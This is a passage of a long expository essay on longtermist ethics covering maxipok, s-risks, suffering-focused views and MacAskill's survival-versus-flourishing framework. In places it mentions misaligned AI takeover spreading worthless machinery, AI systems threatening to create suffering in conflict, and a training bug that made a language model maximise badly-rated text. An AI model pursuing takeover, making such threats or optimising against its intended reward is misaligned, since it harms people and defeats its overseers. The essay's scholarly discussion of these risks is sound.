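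MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim. If things other than pleasure matter, they find it even harder to judge. For instance, they do not know how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### Dividing the universe

Even if valorium exists, one group might devote its territory to it while others build temples or live much as we do. If the first group holds 30 per cent of all star systems, the future has roughly 30 per cent of its possible value. That share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and people could influence it before settlement begins. Individuals may also divide their wealth among good causes, mistaken ones and themselves.

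Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, the group that makes valorium will get 30 per cent of the universe's resources. Raising that share to 31 per cent has a trajectory impact of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point has an existential impact of 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. Raising the share is therefore worth three times as much, even though nobody would call losing one per cent of the universe's resources an existential catastrophe.

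Another forum commenter argued that dividing resources could support Dichotomy instead. If space contained a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and every surviving future would be worth about the same. The mathematics is right if the groups are independent. For example, if there are ten equal groups and each has a 30 per cent chance of making valorium, the share of resources that goes to valorium will typically be within about 15 percentage points of 30 per cent. With a million groups, it will typically be within about 0.05 percentage points.

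But averaging removes only the luck of individual groups, not the effects of factors they share. The settlers might all rely on similar AI systems or inherit the same treaty. If a better treaty raised every group's chance from 30 to 31 per cent, the average would rise by one percentage point, almost certainly so with a million groups. Dichotomy requires that no action could achieve this. The commenter said the average would be hard to influence, which may be true, but that is a claim about politics before settlement and does not follow from the number of groups.

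The other general objection is that we are uncertain how the values of possible futures are distributed. Suppose someone gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that futures cluster near 0 and near 100, and that they are spread evenly between 0 and 100. There is then a 40 per cent chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because the best futures might be far better if the first hypothesis is true, and that hypothesis might then dominate the expected value. Imagine two theories on which stubbing a toe is equally bad. On one, the best use of resources is ten times as good as most others, and on the other it is a thousand times as good. Far more is at stake on the second theory, so it could determine what to do even if it is less likely to be true.

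The same reasoning would also favour a theory on which the best use is a hundred thousand times as good, and then one on which it is ten billion times as good. Unless confidence in these theories falls as fast as the multiples rise, the most extreme theory always determines the choice, which is fanaticism again. The effect also depends on assuming that the theories agree on how bad a stubbed toe is. It disappears if they agree instead on how much better the best possible outcome is than nothing.

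Someone deciding about the world government can avoid most of this by asking how likely its 5 per cent loss is to last. If there is an even chance that later generations would abandon the government's authoritarian habits and lose nothing in the long run, the expected loss is 2.5 per cent, still more than the 1 per cent gain in survival. The government would be the better choice only if one were over 80 per cent confident that the damage would disappear.

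Some people are that confident about almost everything except extinction. But their confidence would be a reason to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, which is different from maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### Maxipok as a heuristic

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* on the EA Forum, calls it a "type error" to describe maxipok as false, because a heuristic cannot be true or false. Any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and he thinks people should ask how often maxipok gives good answers compared with other rules they might have adopted. He uses "strong maxipok" for the claim that nearly all impartial consequentialists should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he has argued against it. Even when he broadly accepted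 maxipok, he says, he might not have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version. Before he gives up the heuristic, he wants proof that better actions exist, practical guidance for finding them, and an argument that people who followed that guidance would do more good.

This is a fair reply to the world-government example, since one counterexample does not make a rule of thumb useless. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on than the alternatives. As another commenter noted, the United States, China and Russia might promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. However, a rule of thumb cannot justify dismissing other long-term work without examining it. Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four" was a much stronger claim, though he applied it only to standard utilitarians.

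Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy that he finds more plausible. Some forms of lock-in would have predictable long-term effects and move humanity away from the best outcomes. He suspects that most of these would make the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would be existential catastrophes. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

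On this view, an actual world government might have a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth almost nothing, and otherwise do no lasting harm. A steady 5 per cent loss of value would be unlikely. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the risk of tyranny counts as existential impact, so maxipok gives the right answer. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Assumption about the world government | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total | Does maxipok favour it? |
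|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents a 1% risk and certainly costs 5% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Yes, wrongly |
| It prevents the same risk for ten centuries and certainly costs 5% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Yes, rightly |
| It prevents a 1% risk but has a 5% chance of becoming a worthless tyranny | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | No, rightly |

The weaker Dichotomy is easier to believe than the original, but neither side has much evidence about how many lock-ins would be mild. Worthless tyrannies are easy to imagine, and so are constitutions that would permanently favour one class of citizens while leaving everyone fairly well off. Someone who expects most lock-ins to be worthless tyrannies can still use maxipok, provided they count the risk of tyranny as carefully as the risk of extinction.

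MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with the advice to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that happen. They want people to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Existential risks can qualify, as can decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that this does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. The new advice is harder to follow than maxipok, because people must first know which lock-ins are bad. As a partial solution, *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes preparing the world for a good process of reflection without yet committing to a particular version. This would complement efforts to reduce existential risk.

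Maxipok and the broader advice will usually lead to the same conclusion about a project such as asteroid detection, which does little except make extinction less likely. They are most likely to differ on proposals that make humanity safer by giving someone lasting power, where a small permanent loss can outweigh the gain in safety.

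## Futures worse than extinction

In the world-government examples, catastrophe had a value of 0, and a future without one was assumed to be worth more. The case for putting extinction prevention first similarly depends on survival having a positive expected value, though its defenders often don't say so. If the future would be bad on average, preventing extinction does harm, and a larger future makes the harm greater.

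Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses a simple model to examine the premise. A long future has ten billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of life. It is worth 10¹⁹ if nearly everyone is extremely happy and −10¹⁹ if nearly everyone is in torment. He supposes that the happy version has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. Otherwise humanity either has a middling future worth 10¹¹ or, with a probability of 1 per cent, goes extinct within a century, which is worth almost nothing. The expected value is about

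10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁹ − 10⁻⁷ × 10¹⁹ + 0.99 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9.9 × 10¹³.

The total is positive because Pettigrew assumes the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. He says longtermists base this assumption on the long rise in wellbeing so far. If the miserable future's probability were slightly above 1 in 100,000, the total would be negative, even with a 99 per cent chance of a middling future worth having. A thousand years of progress is weak evidence about which of two such unlikely futures is more likely.

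The verdict can also change even if the probabilities stay the same. Pettigrew argues that morality may permit, or even require, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. One simple rule is to treat a probability p of doing better as if it were p^1.5. The chance of the happy future then counts as about 3 in 100 million and the chance of the miserable one as 1.5 in 10 million, so the total is about −10¹². The rule is only fairly cautious, since someone who followed it would still prefer an even chance of 100 happy years to 30 for certain. Pettigrew leaves open whether the result is a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, and he does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. But the result undercuts Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that risk aversion strengthens their case, at least where extinction is concerned, because extinction is not the worst outcome in the model.

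### How suffering could grow

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives an example of an s-risk that is not an existential catastrophe. A future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones would have achieved nearly all its potential, yet it would contain more than a quadrillion unhappy beings for every person alive today.

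*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of other aims from suffering that someone causes on purpose. Baumann's example of the first is factory farming, where animals live in misery because that is the cheapest way to produce meat. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann defines an s-risk as suffering that would exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even factory farming on this scale does not qualify.

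Digital minds could suffer on a large scale if a civilisation used enormous numbers of them as workers, or simulated conscious beings for research or entertainment. Pain evolved because it helps animals learn, so digital minds that learn from something like pain might also be more efficient, and their owners might not pay extra for painless ones. This assumes that software can suffer, which philosophers dispute. People who settled other planets might also take wildlife, which would endure hunger, disease and predation there as it does on Earth.

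Predicting deliberate cruelty requires fewer assumptions about technology, because people have so often been cruel. A ruler might torment digital prisoners out of sadism or punish wrongdoers forever out of vengeance. Powerful AI systems in conflict might threaten to create suffering because their opponents want to prevent it. Such threats could lead to disaster even if neither side wanted suffering for its own sake, just as countries fight wars that leave both worse off.

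DiGiovanni also describes a "near miss", in which designers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. An AI with an arbitrary goal would probably be indifferent to suffering, but a small error might make an AI trained to reduce suffering try to increase it. OpenAI researchers once made a harmless mistake of this kind. They meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

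Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses. Althaus and Gloor reply to doubts about any one route to disaster by pointing out that many unlikely routes can add up. Twenty independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The arithmetic is right, but it isn't evidence that any of the routes has a 1 per cent chance. Althaus and Gloor also admit that many of the same processes could create happy minds by accident. They expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, but they reject the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists had given them.

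### The hellish-future argument

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose the only alternative is a technology that will either make this hell ten times larger or painlessly end civilisation before the hell begins. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper prints "less than 0.1", apparently by mistake.) MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that hells get worse in proportion to their size, although making a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem to make it nearly ten times better. They conclude that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

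Now suppose that goodness does have a limit, and that their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people is close to it. Call the value of that utopia 1, and suppose that a hell using the resources of one star system is worth −1, which is probably too generous to the hell. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so a hell that used all of them would be worth −10²². If its probability is q, survival is worth at most about

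1 − q × 10²²,

which is negative if q is more than one in 10²². A probability of one in a trillion would make survival worth about −10 billion. MacAskill and Assadi expect that a very small number of future actors might try to maximise the bad, so it's hard to see how q could be low enough.

They present this as a problem for bounded value, not as a reason to end humanity. The ceiling on value was supposed to support maxipok, but if badness has no floor, it implies the opposite, that promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do. People also adopt a ceiling to avoid fanaticism, but without a floor, a tiny chance of an enormous loss still dominates their decisions. Adding a floor would prevent this, though tormenting another trillion beings would then make an already terrible future hardly any worse.

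The argument is much weaker without the ceiling on how good the future can be. If 10²² star systems full of flourishing could be as good as the same number full of torment would be bad, whether the future's expected value is positive or negative depends on which is more likely, as in Pettigrew's model.

### Giving suffering more weight

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, matters much more than creating happiness. On some of these views, enough happiness can make up for any suffering. A person who holds such a view might expect the future to contain a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, but think it takes a thousand units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. For that person, survival has negative expected value. On stricter views, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

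One argument for these views is a harsher version of the repugnant conclusion. Compare a world of 10 billion people who each have a wellbeing of 100 with a world where 20 billion people are in agony at −100 and another 40 trillion have lives barely worth living at 0.1. The totals are 1 trillion and 2 trillion, so the total view ranks the second world higher. Giving suffering more weight through a finite exchange rate doesn't prevent this result, because enough extra lives at 0.1 will still outweigh the agony. The stricter views avoid it, but they imply that one person's agony could make a galaxy of otherwise happy people worse than an empty one. Their defenders also have to explain where ordinary pain, which happiness can outweigh, becomes pain that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

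Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues from the ethics of risk instead. A driver may put pedestrians in slightly greater danger to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He thinks that preserving humanity to create happy lives resembles the second case. It relieves nothing bad, the people who would suffer if things went wrong cannot consent, and they would mostly not be the people who would have been happy if things had gone well. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not make severe, large-scale suffering more likely.

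The comparison is less convincing when a measure also saves people alive now, as nearly all measures against extinction do, because those people are more like the injured passenger. Knutsson counts their deaths as a reason to prevent extinction, but he in effect holds what Torres calls an equivalence view, so he doesn't count the loss of future happiness as a further reason.

### Grounds for optimism

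Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that people in the future will mostly want things we value or are neutral about, and that hardly anyone will want exactly what we think is bad. If people can get what they want, good should therefore outweigh bad. This argument is a good answer to fears about sadism, but a weaker one to fears about suffering as a by-product, since people can want cheap meat without wanting animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also extrapolated from today's world to one in which humans and animals spread through space. Their model gave a positive value when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

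Misery might also be limited if beings can end their lives when living becomes worse than not existing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take the low suicide rate as some evidence that most human lives are worth living, but they note that people can value a life that contains more suffering than happiness, and that the suffering of the worst off might outweigh everyone else's happiness. Most victims in the s-risk scenarios, however, would be unable to choose to end their lives. Farm animals cannot do so now, and someone who created digital minds to exploit them or to threaten an enemy would have strong reasons to prevent this.

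The hope that wise survivors would prevent the suffering relies on the option value of survival, which Rozendal thinks is small. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, and put more weight on the possibility that others would settle space if humans died out. On MacAskill's rough figures, the chance of that is 75 per cent. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement of space at −1. If the others would do more than a third more harm than we would, the expected value of extinction would be below −1, and even the pessimist should hope that humanity survives. Nobody knows whether they would be crueller or kinder than us, though they would start later and might reach less of the universe.

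### Why most pessimists do not favour extinction

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures. Someone who dislikes the odds might want fewer tickets, but Althaus and Gloor recommend ensuring that as few tickets as possible carry terrible prizes. In Pettigrew's model, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth about 10⁹. Cutting the chance of the miserable future by a tenth of its present level would be worth about 10¹¹, a hundred times as much, though it might be far harder to do. People who reject his valuation of happy lives could still welcome that reduction.

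There are also moral reasons not to end humanity against its will. Doing so would mean killing billions of people who have a right to live, and a forecast about distant centuries is a very weak justification for that. The forecast might also be wrong, and nobody could undo the mistake. A catastrophe that killed most people but not everyone could leave a more brutal society to rebuild, making terrible futures more likely.

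Cooperation is another reason. If one group lobbies against settling space for fear of suffering and another lobbies in favor, their efforts may cancel out. Both could do better by agreeing to make any settlement more humane. Althaus and Gloor urge people who fear s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, partly because other people's values have their own legitimacy.

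### Where the two aims meet and part

| Measure | Extinction risk | S-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing war between great powers | Lower | Lower, because war encourages hatred, threats and revenge |
| Keeping sadistic or psychopathic people out of power | Probably lower | Lower |
| Building disaster shelters | Lower | Perhaps higher, if survivors rebuild with worse values |
| Settling space | Lower for some dangers | Perhaps higher, because far more beings could suffer |
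| Aligning AI with its designers' aims | Lower | Unclear |
| Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds | Little direct effect | Probably lower, but people might then create more such minds |

Disaster shelters are the clearest case of a trade-off. They help only after a catastrophe, and Althaus and Gloor fear that the survivors might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than we do now. Someone who thinks the future will be very good on average should still build shelters, but someone who thinks it will be only slightly better than nothing might prefer to spend the money on preventing war.

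Alignment work is harder to judge because it could stop an uncontrolled AI from filling space with suffering workers, but it could also give a cruel ruler an obedient tool, and partial success could bring about a near miss. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that it reliably reduces s-risks, and favours research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflict. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it tries to prevent as hard as it tries to prevent real suffering. An enemy could then threaten to bring about the harmless thing instead, and nobody would suffer if the enemy carried out the threat. The designers would have to make sure that the surrogate goal did not make the AI easier to threaten, or its enemies would have a reason to make more threats.

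## Comparing survival with a better future

Someone who expects the future to be good on average can try to make it more likely to happen or try to make it better. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that making it better deserves roughly as much priority as making it more likely. He defines Surviving (S) as the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and Flourishing (F) as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The future's expected value is then roughly S × F.

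MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, derives this product by defining value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A civilisation that gets through this century but dies out soon afterwards adds almost nothing, because nearly all the possible value lies in the distant future. That leaves

P(survive this century) × P(survive later, given that) × expected value if both happen.

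MacAskill assumes that nobody today can change the middle term. He drops it because it then multiplies the value of every option by the same number and so cannot affect their ranking. On this assumption, the recurring risk that Thorstad describes makes both kinds of work less valuable but doesn't change how they compare.

The "best feasible future" here means one at the 99.99th percentile of value, so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. On a scale where that future is worth 100% , a future is near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A good future is therefore near-worthless if it is less than a thousandth as good as the best feasible one. MacAskill doesn't set the threshold at exactly zero because even a world run by misaligned AI would probably contain something of value.

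By this definition, humanity survives under a permanent dictatorship worth 1 per cent of the best feasible future. Bostrom would call that a flawed realisation, and therefore an existential catastrophe. MacAskill admits that the line is awkward, since some AI takeovers and coups fall on each side of it. His dispute with people who put existential risk first is also partly about labels, because Bostrom would class preventing such a dictatorship as existential risk reduction, while MacAskill would class it as work on Flourishing.

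### How far each factor could rise

In his main example, MacAskill sets S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point would increase this to 0.081, and raising F by one point would increase it to 0.088. The gain from raising F is eight times as large, and in general the ratio of the two gains is S/F.

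He prefers to compare equal proportions of the two shortfalls. S is 20 points short of 100 per cent and F is 90 points short. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in S raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in F raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. In general, this ratio is S(1 − F)/[F(1 − S)].

The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last three extend the calculation to much higher risk.

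| S | F | Value of one point of F, relative to one point of S | Value of removing 1% of the shortfall in F, relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Some people do think the risk is that high. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025) in March 2025, the campaigner Greg Colbourn estimated a roughly 90 per cent chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments stop its development. At that level of risk, survival has at least as much room for improvement as flourishing if F is 10 per cent or higher.

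Most estimates of the risk are far lower. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* cites about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from superforecasters. These figures cover only extinction, whereas S also falls if an AI takes over and leaves a worthless world. Even if S were only 75 per cent, removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in F would still be worth 27 times as much. For anyone less pessimistic than Colbourn, the result depends mainly on F.

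F is unstable because it depends on a benchmark that humanity will almost certainly never reach. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 units and surviving futures are worth 10 on average. Someone then discovers a 1 in 5,000 chance of a future worth 1,000. The benchmark rises to 1,000, F falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the ratio rises from 36 to nearly 400, even though nobody has become any better at improving the future. The ratios are useful for measuring how much there is to gain, but they don't measure how much of it a project could obtain.

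### Why a surviving future might fall short

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote two of the essays to explain why F is probably low. They compare reaching a near-best future, one at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible future, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew might succeed because the island is large, because they navigate well, or because they send out several scouting boats and only one has to arrive.

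*No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. A single moral mistake can make a rich, peaceful and free society lose most of the value it could have had. It might mistreat its digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or leave most of space empty when good lives could have filled it. Past societies prospered while keeping slaves, and present ones keep billions of animals in factory farms.

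Several smaller failures can have the same effect if they multiply. If a future's value is the product of six independent factors, and each is 70 per cent as good as it could be, the future is worth 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent of the maximum, even though no single factor need look like a disaster. If the factors add instead, the future is worth 70 per cent of the maximum. Multiplication seems right for a mistake that affects every life, such as a false theory of wellbeing, but less so for one that affects only some regions or groups.

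*Convergence and Compromise* examines whether later generations would reach a near-best future anyway. This could happen if most people came to the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it. If only a minority did, they might still get much of what they wanted by trading with everyone else. But they couldn't bargain with a dictator who already owned everything, and some groups might make threats instead of offering trades.

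Wise AI advisers might help, but only if people listened to them. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts that the world would give up meat because a superintelligence called it terrible, and notes that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. The blogger, who now works for Forethought, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten.

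The post illustrates this with a 10 per cent risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future. Other surviving futures are worth 1 per cent as much. F is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9 per cent, and removing the whole extinction risk is worth 0.0109. Raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points would do as much good. (The post prints 1.9, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

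Nobody can measure F, and an estimate of 10 per cent is mostly a judgement about ethics. If there is a low limit on how valuable a future can be, as some defenders of Dichotomy think, an ordinary good future might be close to the best one, and survival would again be the larger problem.

### Which worlds get saved, and who would replace us

Two further arguments lower the estimated value of working on survival. The first comes from the economist Philip Trammell. MacAskill's supplement gives a version in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. In a badly run one, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. F therefore averages 10 per cent and the risk averages 20 per cent.

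Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that their world is badly run is 0.5 × 0.38/0.2, or 95 per cent. The expected value of F in the rescued world is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent, so the rescue is worth only about a fifth as much as it seemed.

The discount is this large only because the two worlds differ so much. If F were 12 per cent in one world and 8 per cent in the other, with risks of 15 and 25 per cent respectively, F in a rescued world would be 9.5 per cent. The argument is also weaker for asteroids, which threaten well-run and badly run worlds alike.

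MacAskill counters that if AI software can become vastly more efficient, AI may reach dangerous abilities faster, but each computer could also eventually support more value, so a world saved from an AI takeover might have an unusually good future. He thinks Trammell's argument is stronger, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

The second argument is that another species or aliens might take humanity's place. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another species might build a civilisation, so S is higher than estimates of human extinction imply. Aliens lower F instead, because some of humanity's achievements in space would only replace theirs. This effect is fairly small. If aliens would otherwise use half of our resources, and use them as well as we would, F falls from 10 per cent to 7 or 8 per cent.

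At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology over generations. If so, an engineered pandemic that killed all humans would probably end civilisation on Earth for good, because another species would be unlikely to build a new one.

The possibility of replacement doesn't make an AI takeover less worrying, because a misaligned system that spread worthless machinery through space would prevent aliens from using that space. The result might be worse than an empty region. MacAskill doesn't want to reclassify preventing such a takeover as Flourishing work, so he suggests measuring value relative to that outcome instead of extinction.

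### Neglected problems

MacAskill expects survival to attract more money and effort as the dangers become obvious, because most people don't want to die. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay well over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use other star systems well. MacAskill guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving.

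Several people at the symposium doubted the trillion-dollar figure. Tremlett argued that agencies use the $10 million value to choose between small safety measures, so it can't be extrapolated to the end of the country. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked extinction below education and homelessness, which also suggests that public demand for prevention is weaker than the figure implies.

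It is also unclear what counts as work on a better future. In the debate *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one participant pointed out that environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement try to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that few people are thinking about what follows advanced AI. This reply seems fair for the rights of digital minds or the ownership of distant stars. It is less convincing for preserving democracy, although MacAskill notes that even there very few people work on preventing AI-enabled coups.

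### Can anyone make the future better?

MacAskill says that if his case fails, it probably fails on tractability. A company or a foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement. Rights for AI systems and rules for settling space need laws, often international ones, and those laws would leave some people worse off. A generation that profits from AI labour may not want to give AI systems rights.

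Work on making the future better could also come too late or too early. AI safety took many years to become a useful field, and superintelligence might arrive before a new field could do the same. MacAskill thinks this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Some questions, such as who owns other star systems, may not need answers until AI systems can do most of the thinking, and early proposals could prove irrelevant or have unexpected effects. MacAskill replies that the work could still be very valuable even if its value is discounted by 90 per cent, and that some opportunities may close early.

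He also argues that tractability varies less than people expect. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only a hundredth, so solving a tenth takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. He thinks few problems are that hard. But Bentham's Bulldog reckons that only about ten people are working specifically on a near-best long-term future. A thousand times as many would be ten thousand people, so a new field like this could be that hard without anyone having noticed yet.

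MacAskill finds the history of AI safety more persuasive. About a decade ago, he thought that preventing an AI takeover was hardly tractable, and there was almost nowhere to work on it except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers later found useful projects and started dozens of organisations. This shows that early pessimism can be wrong, but it is only one example, and people rarely write histories of fields where researchers never found useful work.

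The same approach could work here if people started with small versions of the later problems. They could decide what values today's AI systems should have, or who may mine asteroids, and so set precedents for larger decisions. Bentham's Bulldog lists other proposals:

- expiry dates on agreements that AI systems would enforce
- a requirement to use some of the resources in space for especially valuable purposes
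- measures to slow AI progress while institutions catch up

These proposals answer the complaint that there is nothing to do, but nobody has shown how much any of them would raise F.

MacAskill estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as Surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these figures make Flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as high a priority. He concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". His caution seems sensible, since the tractability estimate is little more than a guess and could easily be too high by a factor of a hundred.

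### Whose idea of better?

People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a catastrophe killing everyone would be terrible. In the debate thread, Tremlett gave this as a reason for favouring survival. He argued that most moral views recommend preventing extinction, and he knew of no other way of shaping the future with such wide support. He also thought that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him today.

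Another commenter replied that if our ideas of a good future are so unreliable, we can't be confident that survival will be good either. But Tremlett needs only a weaker claim. A person can think it good to have descendants without wanting to choose their religion or form of government.

Wide support also makes a project more likely to succeed. MacAskill agreed at the symposium that it makes survival more tractable, but he thought the neglect of other work mattered more. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, described that other work, the attempts to change humanity's long-run course, as power grabs by people with particular values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, though it was roughly his own.

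MacAskill responds to such worries by proposing that we aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Aiming for this is much less presumptuous than designing a utopia, but it is still controversial, since a devout believer may not want future generations to reconsider the faith. Because viatopia includes survival, anyone who works towards it is pursuing both survival and a better future.

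Some people have moral reasons to prefer Flourishing even if it is harder. Michael St Jules, another symposium participant, saw no benefit in creating people for their own sake. In his view, preventing extinction saves the billions who would otherwise die, while improving a future that will happen anyway could help far more. MacAskill objected that this view faces the non-identity problem. St Jules largely agreed, and appealed to wider person-affecting views that avoid it.

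### The Existential Choices debate

These exchanges were part of a debate week that the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism community, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed with the statement Tremlett had set, that an extra worker or donor would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. A retrospective, *All Forum events I've been involved in*, gives totals of 370 votes, 14 posts and 457 comments. *Best of*, a round-up of the week, has a chart of the final vote.

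The vote is hard to interpret because "our" in the statement referred to Earth-originating intelligent life. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Most AI safety work therefore counted as work on better futures, although many people see it as the main way to prevent human extinction. Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement largely for this reason, while another user ignored the definition and voted for it. Tremlett later proposed that a world containing only AI systems without consciousness or moral value should count as extinct, but Cotton-Barratt objected to putting a moral judgement into the question.

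Estimates of the risk also depended on how it was defined. At the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth disappears this century at much less than 1 per cent, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI systems. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1 to 5 per cent. Colbourn put the risk at 90 per cent, assuming that AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important.

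Mogensen raised a more basic difficulty there. Extinction is permanent, but improvements to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. He asked whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, for reasons he later set out in "Persistent Path-Dependence". Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. If improvements usually fade, a low F is regrettable, but people today can do little to raise it.

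Others saw little practical use in choosing between survival and a better future. The forum user jackva argued in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably serve one aim and not the other, and that debating the trade-off in public could alienate allies. A post summarised on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page similarly argued that work aimed purely at a better future seems to achieve less than work that also makes survival more likely. Preventing an AI-enabled coup or slowing a reckless race to build superintelligence could serve both aims.

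This objection is strongest for AI policy, where one decision can affect who survives, who holds power and what values AI systems have. It is weaker elsewhere. For example, if a foundation is choosing between funding ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses and funding research on property rights in space, the lamps would contribute almost entirely to survival and the research mostly to flourishing.

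## Judging AI development by the interests of people alive now

The debate about survival and flourishing mostly concerns people who would live in the distant future. But about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon people alive today should want superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well they live.

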